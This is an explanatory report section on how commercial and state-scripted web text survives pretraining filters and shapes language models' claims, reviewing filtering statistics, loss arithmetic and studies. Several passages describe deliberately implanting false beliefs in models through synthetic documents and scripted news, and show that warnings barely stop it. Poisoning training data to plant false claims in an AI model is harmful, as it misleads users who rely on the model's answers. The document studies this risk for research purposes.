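Many pipelines then score each remaining document with a classifier and keep the highest-scoring ones. Two well-known open classifiers are FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-fasttext.

To build FineWeb-Edu, the developers asked Llama-3-70B, a large model from Meta, to rate the educational value of sample web pages. They then trained a much smaller model to imitate the ratings and used it to select 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens.

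DCLM-fasttext is simpler. Li and colleagues trained it on positive and negative examples to identify text that resembles a reference collection, based on words and pairs of neighbouring words. Wettig and colleagues describe that collection as mostly conversations with GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Li and colleagues compared this approach with several others, such as favouring pages that many other pages link to, or asking a language model whether a document is helpful. They chose it because models trained on its selections did best on benchmarks. They also found that human judgements of quality were of limited use for identifying good training data.

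Neither classifier was trained to detect commercial interest, because neither had examples labelled for it. A crude sales pitch may get a low educational score, but only as a side effect. A buying guide that explains the difference between latex and memory foam, then recommends a mattress that earns the publisher a commission, still teaches the reader something. Idahl and colleagues object to single quality scores in general because a document can have high educational value and heavy commercial bias at once.

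DCLM-fasttext may even favour some marketing, because it rewards text that resembles GPT-4's output. GPT-4 often answers requests for advice with a list of options and a short explanation of each, which is also the format of a listicle. A list of mattresses that a marketer generated with a chatbot might therefore score higher than one that a person wrote, although this is only a guess from how the classifier was trained. Bahri and colleagues could treat resemblance to machine-written text as a sign of poor quality, because the models of 2020 were much worse than GPT-4 and often wrote nonsense.

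### Shops go, lists stay

Wettig and colleagues applied both classifiers to their cleaned corpus of 200 billion tokens, each time keeping the highest-scoring 30 billion or so. The table gives the results for the five formats that look at least partly commercial. The last two rows are calculated from their percentages.

| Format | Before | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
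| Product page | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Organisational news | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Listicle | 3.1% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Spam and ads | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Organisational "about" page | 1.7% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| All five formats | 21.9% | 11.4% | 8.2% |
| Listicles as a share of the five | 14% | 25% | 38% |

Both classifiers cut the commercial share of the text by about half or more, mostly by removing product pages. The share of listicles barely changed, which means they were removed at about the same rate as the text overall, of which only about 15% survived. Developers usually train on a set number of tokens, so a format's share determines how much of it a model is trained on. A model trained on the DCLM-fasttext selection instead of the unfiltered corpus would be trained on about a quarter as much text from product pages and about the same amount from listicles.

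The rise from 14% to 25% or 38% suggests that the filters are better at removing pages that look like shops than pages that look like advice. Other formats that could contain affiliate reviews fit this pattern less well. Personal blogs fall from 22.9% to 16.2% under FineWeb-Edu but rise to 26.0% under DCLM-fasttext, while user reviews decline with both filters, to 0.2% and 1.2% respectively. "Nonfiction writing", where a classifier might well put an advertorial, grows from 6.6% to 13.7% and 11.0%.

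The listicle calculation is limited because the label includes non-commercial lists. A filter could discard every "10 best mattresses" and keep "10 causes of the First World War" without changing the overall share of listicles. Wettig and colleagues have evidence that the choice of documents within a format matters, especially for DCLM-fasttext. They trained models on randomly chosen documents, matching the proportions of topics and formats that each classifier had produced. This reproduced 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average benchmark gain, but only 35% of DCLM-fasttext's. The rest of the gain presumably came from picking better documents within each category, which might sometimes mean less commercial ones.

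Settling the question would require grading the surviving listicles for commercial bias. The closest check is an audit of Nemotron-CC, an English corpus whose documents were sorted into five quality tiers by several classifiers working together. Idahl and colleagues took 10,000 documents from each tier and annotated them with their own models. Higher tiers had better writing and less padding on average, but even the "high" tier contained documents graded as heavily promotional or pure marketing, the two worst grades for commercial bias. Because the grades depend on wording, that tier may hold more commercial text than the audit found.

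### Why benchmarks favour reviews over advertisements

Developers choose filters largely by training small models on the filtered text and comparing their benchmark scores. Myntti and colleagues used this method to compare several registers. They trained a model of 1.71 billion parameters on each register for up to 100 billion tokens, then tested the models on nine standard benchmarks of reasoning and general knowledge.

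The three worst models were trained on informational persuasion (the register of advertisements and commercial sites), song lyrics, and machine-translated text. All three did worse than random guessing on a set of difficult science questions. The model trained on opinion, which includes reviews, came fourth among the register models, well ahead of the one trained on news. It was especially good at questions about common sense and social situations.

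A model trained on the full mixture of registers beat nearly all the single-register models, so variety helps. Some mixtures of selected registers did better still, and the best also beat a model trained on FineWeb. Adding opinion to a mix of instructions and descriptions improved the results considerably.

This experiment measured accuracy on nine benchmarks, none of which tests product recommendations or whether a model repeats a seller's claims. The opinion model might have learned many paid recommendations without scoring lower. Training on advertisements led to poor scores for the persuasion model, perhaps because advertisements contain little explanation or reasoning, but those scores don't show that advertising makes a model biased.

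A developer who follows the benchmarks therefore has a reason to cut advertisements and keep reviews, whatever their view of commercial influence. Wettig and colleagues found a similar incentive when they searched for the best mix of formats. They trained 512 tiny models on different mixtures and used the results to predict which mixture would do best on MMLU, which tests academic and professional knowledge, and HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of an everyday description. The recommended mixture reduced product pages to 5.3% and spam to almost nothing, but raised listicles from 3.1% to 5.7%. Listicles would then make up 46% of the wider commercial group, by the same calculation as in the table. Wettig and colleagues warn that such predictions are sensitive to noise, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

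### The case against heavier filtering

A developer could filter much harder by using the annotations from Idahl and colleagues to drop every document with a poor grade for commercial bias. There are reasons to be careful, and the researchers haven't yet tested whether training on text filtered this way improves models.

Commercial pages contain product facts that a model needs, such as dimensions and materials. Web search can supply many of these when a user asks, and should supply prices because they change. But a model trained on very little text about mattresses may be worse at judging what it retrieves, for example at detecting that a claimed thickness is implausible.

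Filtering for educational value can lower a model's performance on tests of everyday knowledge. In tests by Wettig and colleagues, a model trained on the FineWeb-Edu selection scored 56.0% on HellaSwag, compared with 57.5% for a model trained on the corpus before this filtering. FineWeb-Edu roughly halved the share of text about home and hobbies, the topic that includes furniture, from 5.9% to 3.0%, and DCLM-fasttext cut it to 2.4%. The mixture that the researchers' method recommended for HellaSwag alone had nearly three times the usual share of this text. When they set a target for each topic and format and applied FineWeb-Edu separately within each, the HellaSwag score rose to 62.5%. The loss can therefore be avoided, but this means restoring some of the topics in which commercial text is common.

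Rules about surface features can also remove good text. Idahl and colleagues cite a finding by Su and colleagues, who built Nemotron-CC, that standard rules deleted 18% of the tokens their classifiers rated high quality. Models trained on the data performed better when the rules were switched off for those documents.

Filters also remove more pages from some kinds of business than others. Lucy and colleagues simulated removing the lowest-scoring 10% of pages with several older classifiers. One modelled on GPT-3's quality filter removed 21% of the pages from sites about homes and 18% from those about real estate and about cleaning services. Among people who described their own work, home inspectors lost 33% of their pages. The Gopher rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals', and organisations usually lost a larger share even on the same topic. Their pages tended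 to be shorter and more repetitive. Lucy and colleagues didn't test FineWeb-Edu or DCLM-fasttext, so the pattern may differ under newer classifiers, and they didn't record how large each business was.

Filtering probably hurts small sellers more than famous brands, because fewer other pages mention them. If a filter deletes the product pages of a famous mattress brand, the model can still learn about the brand from news articles, forums and dozens of rankings. A local bed maker may have nothing on the web except a catalogue of names and sizes, the kind of page that the rules and classifiers remove most readily. A ranking that omits the bed maker for paying no commission is more likely to pass the filter than the catalogue is.

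## How claims in training text become a model's assertions

Once a page has passed the filters, training handles it like any other text. For each token, the training program computes a penalty, called the loss, from the probability that the model gave it:

loss = −ln p(next token | preceding text)

The loss is 0 when the model gives the actual next token a probability of 1, 0.69 when it gives 0.5, and 4.61 when it gives 0.01. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over the whole corpus. Since the loss doesn't depend on who profits from a sentence, a model that discounts commercial text must have learned to do so because that improved its predictions.

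### Seventy passages against thirty

Suppose a corpus contains 100 passages about mattresses that are identical except for the last word. In 70 of them brand A is the best mattress, and in 30 it is brand B. If the model gives A a probability of *p* and B the rest, its average loss on that word is

L(*p*) = −0.7 ln *p* − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*)

The loss is lowest where 0.7/*p* = 0.3/(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 0.7. At that value the loss is 0.611, compared with 0.693 if the model splits its probability evenly and 0.765 if it gives A a probability of 0.9. The model therefore minimizes its loss by reproducing the proportions in the corpus.

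A chatbot's answers also depend on how it picks words from these probabilities. If it always picks the likeliest word, it outputs A every time, and B never appears despite the 30 passages about it. If it picks words at random according to their probabilities, it outputs A 70% of the time. Many systems fall in between, using a setting called temperature to favour likely words. At a temperature of 0.5, the system squares each probability and rescales the results, so it outputs A 84% of the time. A brand that leads on the web can therefore have a much larger lead in a chatbot's answers.

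In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether small models favour the claims that are most frequent in their training text or those that are true. The training texts contained correct and incorrect solutions to the same mathematical problems. When all the errors followed one false rule and both versions were equally common, the models showed no preference for the correct one. With answers of equal length, the largest model in the main series assigned 49.3% of the probability to the correct answer. When texts with the false rule outnumbered correct ones by 60 to 40, the model ranked the false answer higher in 72% of test pairs. At 80 to 20, it did so in 90%.

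Errors without a pattern were less likely to displace the correct answer. When correct and incorrect answers were equally frequent, the correct answer received 59.0% of the probability and all the possible wrong answers together received 41.0%. The truth also prevailed over one consistent false rule of a different design, so being consistent isn't always enough for an error to prevail. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger.

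If the result carries over to product reviews, a hundred sites that reword the same brochure should influence a model more than a hundred that each praise something different. A model also has less basis for correcting false claims about mattresses than about mathematics, because the rules of arithmetic support the right answer and no comparable rules establish which mattress is best.

### Repetition and wording

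The 70/30 example assumes that the model has learned both brand names well, which takes repetition. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) compared models' accuracy on factual questions with the number of relevant documents in their training data. For a question about where Dante was born, the relevant documents were those that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large open model, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around ten thousand.

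When Kandpal and colleagues deleted relevant documents from the training data and retrained a model, its accuracy on the matching questions fell, which suggests that the documents had helped the model answer them. Rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves, since on another set of questions people were most accurate where there were the fewest relevant documents.

Accuracy also depended on whether the two names appeared together. When fewer than five documents contained both names, the number of documents mentioning only one of them no longer predicted accuracy. This suggests that pages with a mattress brand's name near words like "best mattress" affect a model's answers more than pages that only mention the brand. Counting shared documents is a crude measure, though. In a sample of 300 documents that mentioned both names, only a third contained enough information to answer the question.

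More recent work has found a similar pattern. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. For the 16 models in their main analysis, they fitted the formula

quality = σ(α log₁₀ *P* + β log₁₀ *S* + γ)

where *P* is the number of weights in the model, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. Model size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation in quality. *S* comes from a catalogue of publications and is only a stand-in for how often a topic appears in training data, which Smith and colleagues didn't count.

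Because the formula uses logarithms, going from 100 works to 1,000 helps as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. If brands behave like scholarly topics, a few hundred extra pages could help an obscure mattress maker considerably and a famous one hardly at all. But even a model that recalls the obscure brand won't name it as the best unless the brand is the winner in a large enough share of the passages that name one.

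Varied wording matters as well as the number of pages. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies. They report that when each person's biography always used the same sentences in the same order, a model could memorise the text but answer almost no questions about it. When the wording and order varied, it could also answer questions. The reworded press releases that deduplication misses may therefore teach a model more than exact copies would.

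Word order within a sentence can matter too. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) trained models on sentences that introduced invented names as aliases for famous people. The models did very poorly on questions about an invented name if the training sentences had put the famous person first. By analogy, "The best mattress overall is the Helix Midnight Luxe" may do more to shape a model's answer to "Which mattress is best?" than a sentence that starts with the brand and ends with the praise.

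### Whether the source matters

Suppose that 60 of the 100 passages come from sponsored pages, 54 of which name brand A, and 40 come from forum posts, 16 of which name A, so the total for A is still 70. If the model can distinguish the two groups by a web address, a "sponsored" label or the language of a sales pitch, it can give A a probability of 0.9 on sponsored pages and 0.4 in forum posts, instead of 0.7 in both. This lowers its average loss from 0.611 to 0.464, so training rewards the model for learning which kinds of page tend to praise A.

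Someone who asks a chatbot "Which mattress is best?" provides none of these clues. If the model averages over the kinds of page it has seen, the probability of A is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7

which is what it would be if the model had never learned the difference. The model might instead treat the question like the start of a forum thread and favour B. Nothing in the training loss guarantees either outcome.

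Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, gave models the source of each page by putting its domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text for the first 90% of training. They left the name out for the last 10% so that the models would also work without it. One model with 1.6 billion weights matched the average benchmark score of an ordinary model after training on a third less text.

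The same model then gave better or worse answers depending on the web address placed before the question. On a test of common sense, it scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content, and 54.7% with no address. The model could evidently answer better than it did when given the question alone. For an ordinary model, adding addresses chosen to suit each test hardly changed the average score.

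Replacing the addresses with meaningless codes also worked. Gao and colleagues conclude that the main benefit comes from grouping documents by source. The method therefore doesn't require prior information about a site's reputation, but the model has to learn from the text itself which groups are worth following. The experiments covered benchmark questions and offensive language, so they don't show how the method would affect product recommendations.

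Allen-Zhu and Li found that marking good sources can also help a model store more facts. In their experiment, one-eighth of the training text was useful biographies, and each useful fact appeared 100 times during training. The rest was "junk" biographies, which covered so many people that each one rarely appeared. The junk cut the model's capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20. When the researchers put a special token in front of every useful biography, like putting "wikipedia.org" in front of an encyclopedia article, capacity fell only by a factor of two. The model learned to prioritize the marked text without being told that it was useful.

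"Junk" here means facts that are random and rarely repeated. The closest commercial equivalent is a catalogue full of serial numbers. When the junk consisted of a few facts repeated many times, it didn't interfere with learning the useful ones, so an often-repeated slogan may take up little capacity. We can also learn little from the experiment about conflicts between sources, because the researchers didn't design the junk to contradict the useful text.

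Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether a model learns more from a source that has been reliable. They marked statements with one of two meaningless tags. Statements with the first tag always agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the training data, while those with the second always disagreed. They then trained the model on new statements, some with each tag, without any questions that could confirm or contradict them. Afterwards, the model's answers reflected the new statements with the reliable tag more than those with the unreliable one.

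The effect was small, and the model still absorbed unreliable statements to some extent. The effect also depended on the tags being informative, and it disappeared when a tag was right only half the time. To learn to discount affiliate reviews, a model would need plenty of text showing that their claims are wrong. Forum posts about sagging mattresses might provide some, but other affiliate reviews will often repeat the original claim and make it look reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise a similar concern about conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings, which can also seem consistent because many people repeat them.

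### Training on claims labelled as false

A more direct test is to train a model on a false claim and tell it that the claim is false. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) further trained (fine-tuned) Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, on 40,000 machine-written documents that all supported one false claim, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They mixed in the same number of ordinary web pages and repeated the process for 24 claims.

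The models usually recited the claim and also applied it in indirect tasks, such as programming a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. They kept asserting most of the plausible claims even when researchers told them that they had just learned something false, or when another model argued against the claim over several turns. They were less likely to keep asserting claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity.

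Models typically began to assert a false claim after fine-tuning on 2,000 to 10,000 documents that supported it, or about one to five million tokens. By comparison, the WebOrganizer corpus contains an estimated 1.4 billion tokens of product pages about home and hobbies. But the false documents made up half of the fine-tuning text and all supported a single claim, so the same number scattered through a pretraining corpus would probably have less effect.

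The apparent authority of the sources and explicit warnings made little difference. Training instilled the claims about equally well whether the documents cited real institutions, invented ones or none. Slocum and colleagues also put a notice at the top of every document saying the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version listed the false parts. Both notices weakened the least plausible claims but had little or no effect on the others. When researchers asked the model directly whether to trust the documents, it easily identified them as false.

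Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, got a similar result with Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model. The documents containing false claims had strongly worded warnings at the beginning and end, yet the trained models identified such claims as fictional only about 9% of the time. For the claim that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, the rate was 22%, the same as after training without any warnings. Penman suggests this may be because the warnings make up only a small part of the training text.

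Penman then built a separate network that edits the updates to the model's weights during training, so that the model learns the documents' contents as fiction. Models trained this way identified claims as fictional 76% to 94% of the time, depending on the set of claims. A similar method might teach a model to treat a recommendation as advertising, but the developer would first have to know which documents are advertising.

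A warning tends to work better in a prompt than in training text. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models followed a source more often when the prompt gave the source a better record of accuracy, but they did not fully discount poor sources. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models moved towards a predictor's answers even when the prompt gave the predictor an accuracy no better than chance, or said it was always wrong. Repetition can outweigh credibility. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites work by Schuster and colleagues in which models favoured institutional sources over social media until a less credible source repeated its claim several times.

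Training also tends to have a more lasting effect than prompting. According to *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), when a user pushes back, a model abandons a false belief more easily if it came from a prompt than if it came from training on synthetic documents.

A commission notice is a much weaker warning than a statement that the text is false, because the recommendation below it may well be correct. If explicit warnings barely stop a model from learning a plausible claim, the notice at the top of NCOA's page probably won't stop it either. But the evidence on explicit warnings comes from fine-tuning on a narrow set of documents. In pretraining, a model sees a huge number of pages with and without commission notices, along with text that contradicts those pages, so it may learn a little more from whether a notice is present.

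### What assistant training can change

Later training on sample dialogues and ratings can teach a model to mention drawbacks, hedge its advice or refuse to name a favourite. It can also correct a particular claim if the dialogues cover it. Slocum and colleagues found that synthetic chats implanted false claims about as well as documents did, as long as they trained the model on both sides of the conversation. A developer could presumably implant accurate claims in the same way.

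But sample dialogues can't cover every product on the web, and a model can still state facts from pretraining that the dialogues leave out. In experiments with biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned a model on questions and answers about half the people in its training data, then asked it about the other half. The model could answer many of these questions, although it had seen the facts only in the original biographies. Fine-tuning had taught it to answer questions using what it had learned in pretraining.

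The same may happen with mattresses. A chatbot that has learned to refuse endorsements could still name brand A when the user asks which one it would choose if it had to. Its answer would sound more cautious without much change in the underlying preference.

Reasoning did little to correct the false claims that Slocum and colleagues implanted in Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason at length before it answers. The model switched between the false and the true version during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. The researchers suggest that models may not have learned to use their reasoning to question what they remember. They added the false claims to models that had already been through assistant training, which differs from the usual order. The results show that a trained assistant can absorb and defend such claims, but they are only indirect evidence about what assistant training does to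 claims from pretraining.

### Tracing an assertion to documents

Researchers have three main ways to investigate which documents led a chatbot to say from memory that brand A is best. All three require access to the training data, and two also require the model's weights or the means to train a new model. Outsiders therefore can't use them on most commercial chatbots.

The simplest way to trace a model's assertion to its training data is to search for matching text. OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches trillions of training tokens for the longest stretches of a model's output that appear there word for word. It then retrieves the documents that contain them and ranks those documents by relevance. A match proves that the words were in the corpus, but the model may have learned the claim from a different page, especially if the phrase is as common as "the best mattress overall".

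Failing to find a match proves even less, because the model may have learned the claim from pages that word it differently. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and other identifiers. Every new name broke the match, so for passages of more than 15 tokens OLMoTrace was much worse than a competing tool at ranking the true source near the top. It would probably have similar trouble with a claim that fifty affiliate sites had each put in their own words.

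Influence functions can find documents that share no wording with the answer. They estimate how the model's probability of making an assertion *a* would change if a document *d* had counted slightly more in training:

influence ≈ ∇ln p(*a*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ln p(*d*)

Each ∇ term lists the weight changes that would make the assertion or the document more probable. If the two sets of changes point in similar directions, training on the document also makes the assertion more likely. H describes how the training loss curves as the weights change, and its inverse adjusts the comparison for this curvature. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used a simpler comparison without H. They found that the weight changes for a statement and its matching questions were more similar in direction when the statement had the reliable tag than when it had the unreliable tag.

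A high influence score is evidence that a document contributed to an assertion, but it is an estimate. The matrix H in the formula is far too large to compute exactly for a model with billions of weights, so researchers approximate it. The formula also assumes a small change to training, so it may poorly predict the effect of removing thousands of mattress reviews at once, because each review might have little influence alone even if together they determine the answer.

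Kandpal and colleagues ran a controlled test of whether a model's answers come from relevant documents in its training text. They trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on C4, then deleted every document they had identified as relevant to a sample of trivia questions and trained a new model on the rest. The new model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On questions that had few, both models did poorly and the difference was small. This is strong evidence that the original model learned the answers from the deleted documents as a group, but it doesn't show how much any single document contributed.

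The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus, so the second model also had less training overall. To account for this, Kandpal and colleagues compared the models only on questions whose documents they had deleted. A test of affiliate mattress reviews could avoid the problem by replacing the reviews with an equal amount of other text about mattresses. Researchers would train several models on each version of the corpus, since results can vary by chance, and ask them all the same plain question with web search off. If only the models trained on the reviews favoured brand A, the reviews would be the cause, at least for models of that size trained on that corpus.

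## Evidence that models adopt the framing of interested authors

Deleting documents from a corpus can show where a model learned a fact, such as Dante's birthplace. Framing, which covers both the aspects of a subject that a text stresses and the words it uses, is harder to trace. A chatbot that calls a mattress trial "risk-free", as the maker does, may have learned that framing from commercial text or in some other way.

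Three findings together would show absorption:

- Prevalence: the interested framing is common in the training corpus.
- Recall: the model reproduces the framing from memory, without web search or a hint in the prompt.
- Intervention: changing the amount of such text in training changes the model's answers.

The prevalence of a framing in the training text shows only that the model could have learned it there. Evidence of recall as well doesn't rule out that assistant training taught the framing, or that authors with nothing to sell write the same way. Intervention experiments show that training text can change what a model asserts, as Slocum and colleagues' synthetic documents did for invented facts, but not that ordinary web text has changed what any chatbot in use asserts.

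### News scripted by the state

The strongest evidence concerns Chinese news that the state writes or selects, which Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied in *State media control influences large language models*. They assembled 530,694 newspaper articles traced to government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping. Both commercial and party newspapers ran the scripted articles, so a reader could find the same official text in many newspapers, as with a press release.

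To measure prevalence, they compared these articles with the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl. About 3.1 million of its 189 million documents (1.64%) shared enough five-word sequences with the state's text to count as a match, roughly 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the rate reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of this text had spread elsewhere on the web before it reached the corpus.

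The training data of commercial models is secret, so the researchers looked for traces of it in the models' output. They picked 20-word phrases typical of the state's text, gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each, and checked whether the continuation came close to the original. It did for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. The models had probably seen the state's text in training, but completing its phrases doesn't show that they adopted its point of view.

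Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine annotators compared the answers, which had been translated to hide their original language. They found the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. Larger models showed a bigger gap in a similar test with a language model as judge: 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus.

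The intervention used Llama 2 13b, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. The researchers trained it further on up to 64,000 documents of one of three kinds:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar topics
- ordinary Chinese web pages

The researchers gave every version the same assistant training in English and asked each one 144 questions about China. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two kinds of text also pushed the answers in this direction, though less strongly, so part of the effect comes from training on any Chinese text.

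Training on scripted news changed the model's claims as well as its tone. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on ordinary web pages both answered yes. The version trained on scripted news answered no and described China's socialist system as a form of democracy.

The study by Waight and colleagues is the only work on interested authors that covers prevalence, recall and intervention, but it studies each with a different corpus or model. The corpus count comes from CulturaX, the recall tests from commercial models, and the intervention from Llama 2, a much smaller model. Llama 2 was also trained on the news articles last, and text used late in training tends to influence a model more. Waight and colleagues say they don't know how well the experiment imitates commercial training.

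A similar pattern appeared outside China, across 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Where the press was less free, four commercial models tended to describe the government more favourably in the country's own language than in English. This is a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from others in many ways. But the trend did not appear when the models were asked about the United States or China in the same languages, which is evidence against some languages simply producing more favourable answers.

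### Partisan text

Earlier experiments shifted the political leanings of models that had no assistant training. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of partisan news and social media posts. They then tested each model with the political compass, a questionnaire that scores social and economic views separately. Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. In the most striking case, posts from left-leaning Reddit forums moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, where negative scores are liberal.

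Feng and colleagues also split the collections at 20 January 2017, the day Donald Trump first took office. Models trained on the later text, from a more polarised period, ended up further from the political centre. This is good evidence that changing the training text can change a model's political leaning, but it doesn't show how much partisan text an ordinary corpus contains or whether that amount is enough to matter.

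In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from the training data of three open model families and used language models to label the political ones. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every pretraining corpus, by a factor of 1.66 to 2.55. The researchers then compared each corpus's stance on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, with that of the model trained on it, and found an average correlation of 0.88.

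That number is weaker evidence than it looks. Each correlation is based on eight points, and the one for the Pythia model (0.66) was not statistically significant. The pretraining corpora were also very similar to one another (average correlation 0.96), so a model would probably correlate almost as well with a corpus it was not trained on. Ceron and colleagues say that the result does not show what would happen if someone changed the data.

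### From governments to sellers

Waight and colleagues argue that companies and other large institutions could influence models the same way states can. They expect the influence to be strongest when an institution produces a great deal of text on a subject, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and used mainly in one country.

Openly commercial formats make up roughly 14% to 22% of a cleaned English crawl, far more than the 1.64% of Chinese documents that matched state-coordinated news. Sellers' text also spreads the way the state's does, because affiliate sites and news outlets copy or reword it.

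Sellers compete, so their claims are only partly consistent. If forty mattress makers each call their own mattress the best, those claims partly cancel out. But all of them gain if readers believe that a mattress wears out after eight years or that a better one cures back pain. These shared claims, which promote the whole product category, resemble a government script more than any one company's advertising does. If models absorb commercial framing, it may therefore show up more in answers to "Do I need a new mattress?" than in answers to "Which mattress is best?"

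English mostly doesn't meet the language condition. Llama 2 was trained on so little Chinese text that a few thousand articles could dominate what it learned about Chinese politics, whereas a few thousand English pages about mattresses would be added to millions of others. A closer commercial parallel would be a small language in which shops write most of the text about a product. Such cases exist for state media. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found that state outlets supply 17.8% of all Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages in FineWeb-2, but less than 1% of pages in the English FineWeb corpus.

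A government can also silence its critics, while a seller usually can't suppress forum posts or newspaper reports. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which documents a multilingual model, justifies extra filtering of Russian web text on the grounds that Russian law suppresses other views, so crawled pages on some topics mostly repeat the official one.

Opt-outs can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Among English state-media pages in FineWeb, the share from outlets under government control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li, Haider and colleagues attribute the last sharp rise, which began in late 2024, to publishers blocking crawlers. The number of pages from independent broadcasters fell several-fold, while the number from controlled outlets changed far less. These figures apply 2025 labels to earlier years, but with 2022 labels the share still rises from 33% to 82%. As newspapers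 opt out, sellers' text could likewise make up a larger share of training data.

### Supplements, infant formula and the environment

There is little direct evidence on whether models adopt commercial framing. Several studies cover subjects that sellers write a lot about, but they mostly measure the quality of the answers, not whose framing the answers follow.

Dietary supplements are a useful test case because sellers publish many claims that scientists dispute. *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine* reports low accuracy for Microsoft's Copilot on questions about supplements. Of the 3,081 sources Copilot cited, 72.7% were unverified websites. The researchers suggest that claims from advertisements and personal blogs, which are common on the web and therefore in training data, contributed to the errors.

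This is plausible but untested. Copilot searches the web while it answers, so the errors could have come from the pages it retrieved. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials, also disagree about whether glucosamine helps the joints, so a chatbot's favourable answer does not necessarily come from advertisements. Testing a model without web search would rule out retrieved pages as the source, but *Validity and reliability of ChatGPT's responses on dietary supplements in Japan* notes that few studies have examined ChatGPT on supplements.

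Manufacturers of infant formula publish advice for parents online. *Breastmilk or infant formula?* describes manufacturers' websites with substantial educational material for parents in the United States. An international code from 1981 prohibits promoting formula directly to the public, but the United States has not written any part of it into law. A parent who asks a chatbot about a hungry baby might get advice that originated on one of these sites.

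The closest chatbot study, *Benchmarking AI Chatbots for Maternal Lactation Support*, rates breastfeeding advice on quality, readability and clinical accuracy. An answer could score well on all three and still treat formula as the obvious next step. A test of framing would count how often a model mentions formula unprompted, and compare its wording with manufacturers' websites and with the World Health Organization's advice to breastfeed exclusively for six months.

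Hamish van der Ven and colleagues came closer to studying framing when they asked four chatbots about nine environmental issues. According to Environmental Health News' *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action*, the chatbots consistently proposed incremental changes, stressed the responsibility of governments and played down that of businesses and investors. Vote Earth Now's *How AI narrows our vision of climate solutions*, however, reports that the chatbots assigned businesses some responsibility but overlooked investors and finance. Newer chatbots were as biased as older ones.

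Many of these answers would suit an oil company, but that doesn't show that oil companies were their source. The chatbots also often recommended public awareness and education, as do schools, charities and governments. Treating incremental proposals as a bias also assumes that more radical ones deserve equal attention, which is debatable. Van der Ven, in *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?*, worries that advertising will make the problem worse, but that is a concern about future chatbots, not a finding about training text.

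No published study appears to have compared models' answers about cosmetics or financial products with sellers' framing. The table grades the work described so far.

| Study | Interested authors | Prevalence | Recall | Intervention | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waight and colleagues | Chinese state | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a small open model | 3 |
| Feng and colleagues | Partisan media and forums | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
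| Ceron and colleagues | Left- and right-leaning writers | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| Li, Haider and colleagues | State media | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| Copilot on supplements | Supplement sellers | No | No | No | 0 |
| Chatbots on breastfeeding | Formula makers | No | No | No | 0 |
| Chatbots on the environment | None identified | No | Unclear | No | 0 |

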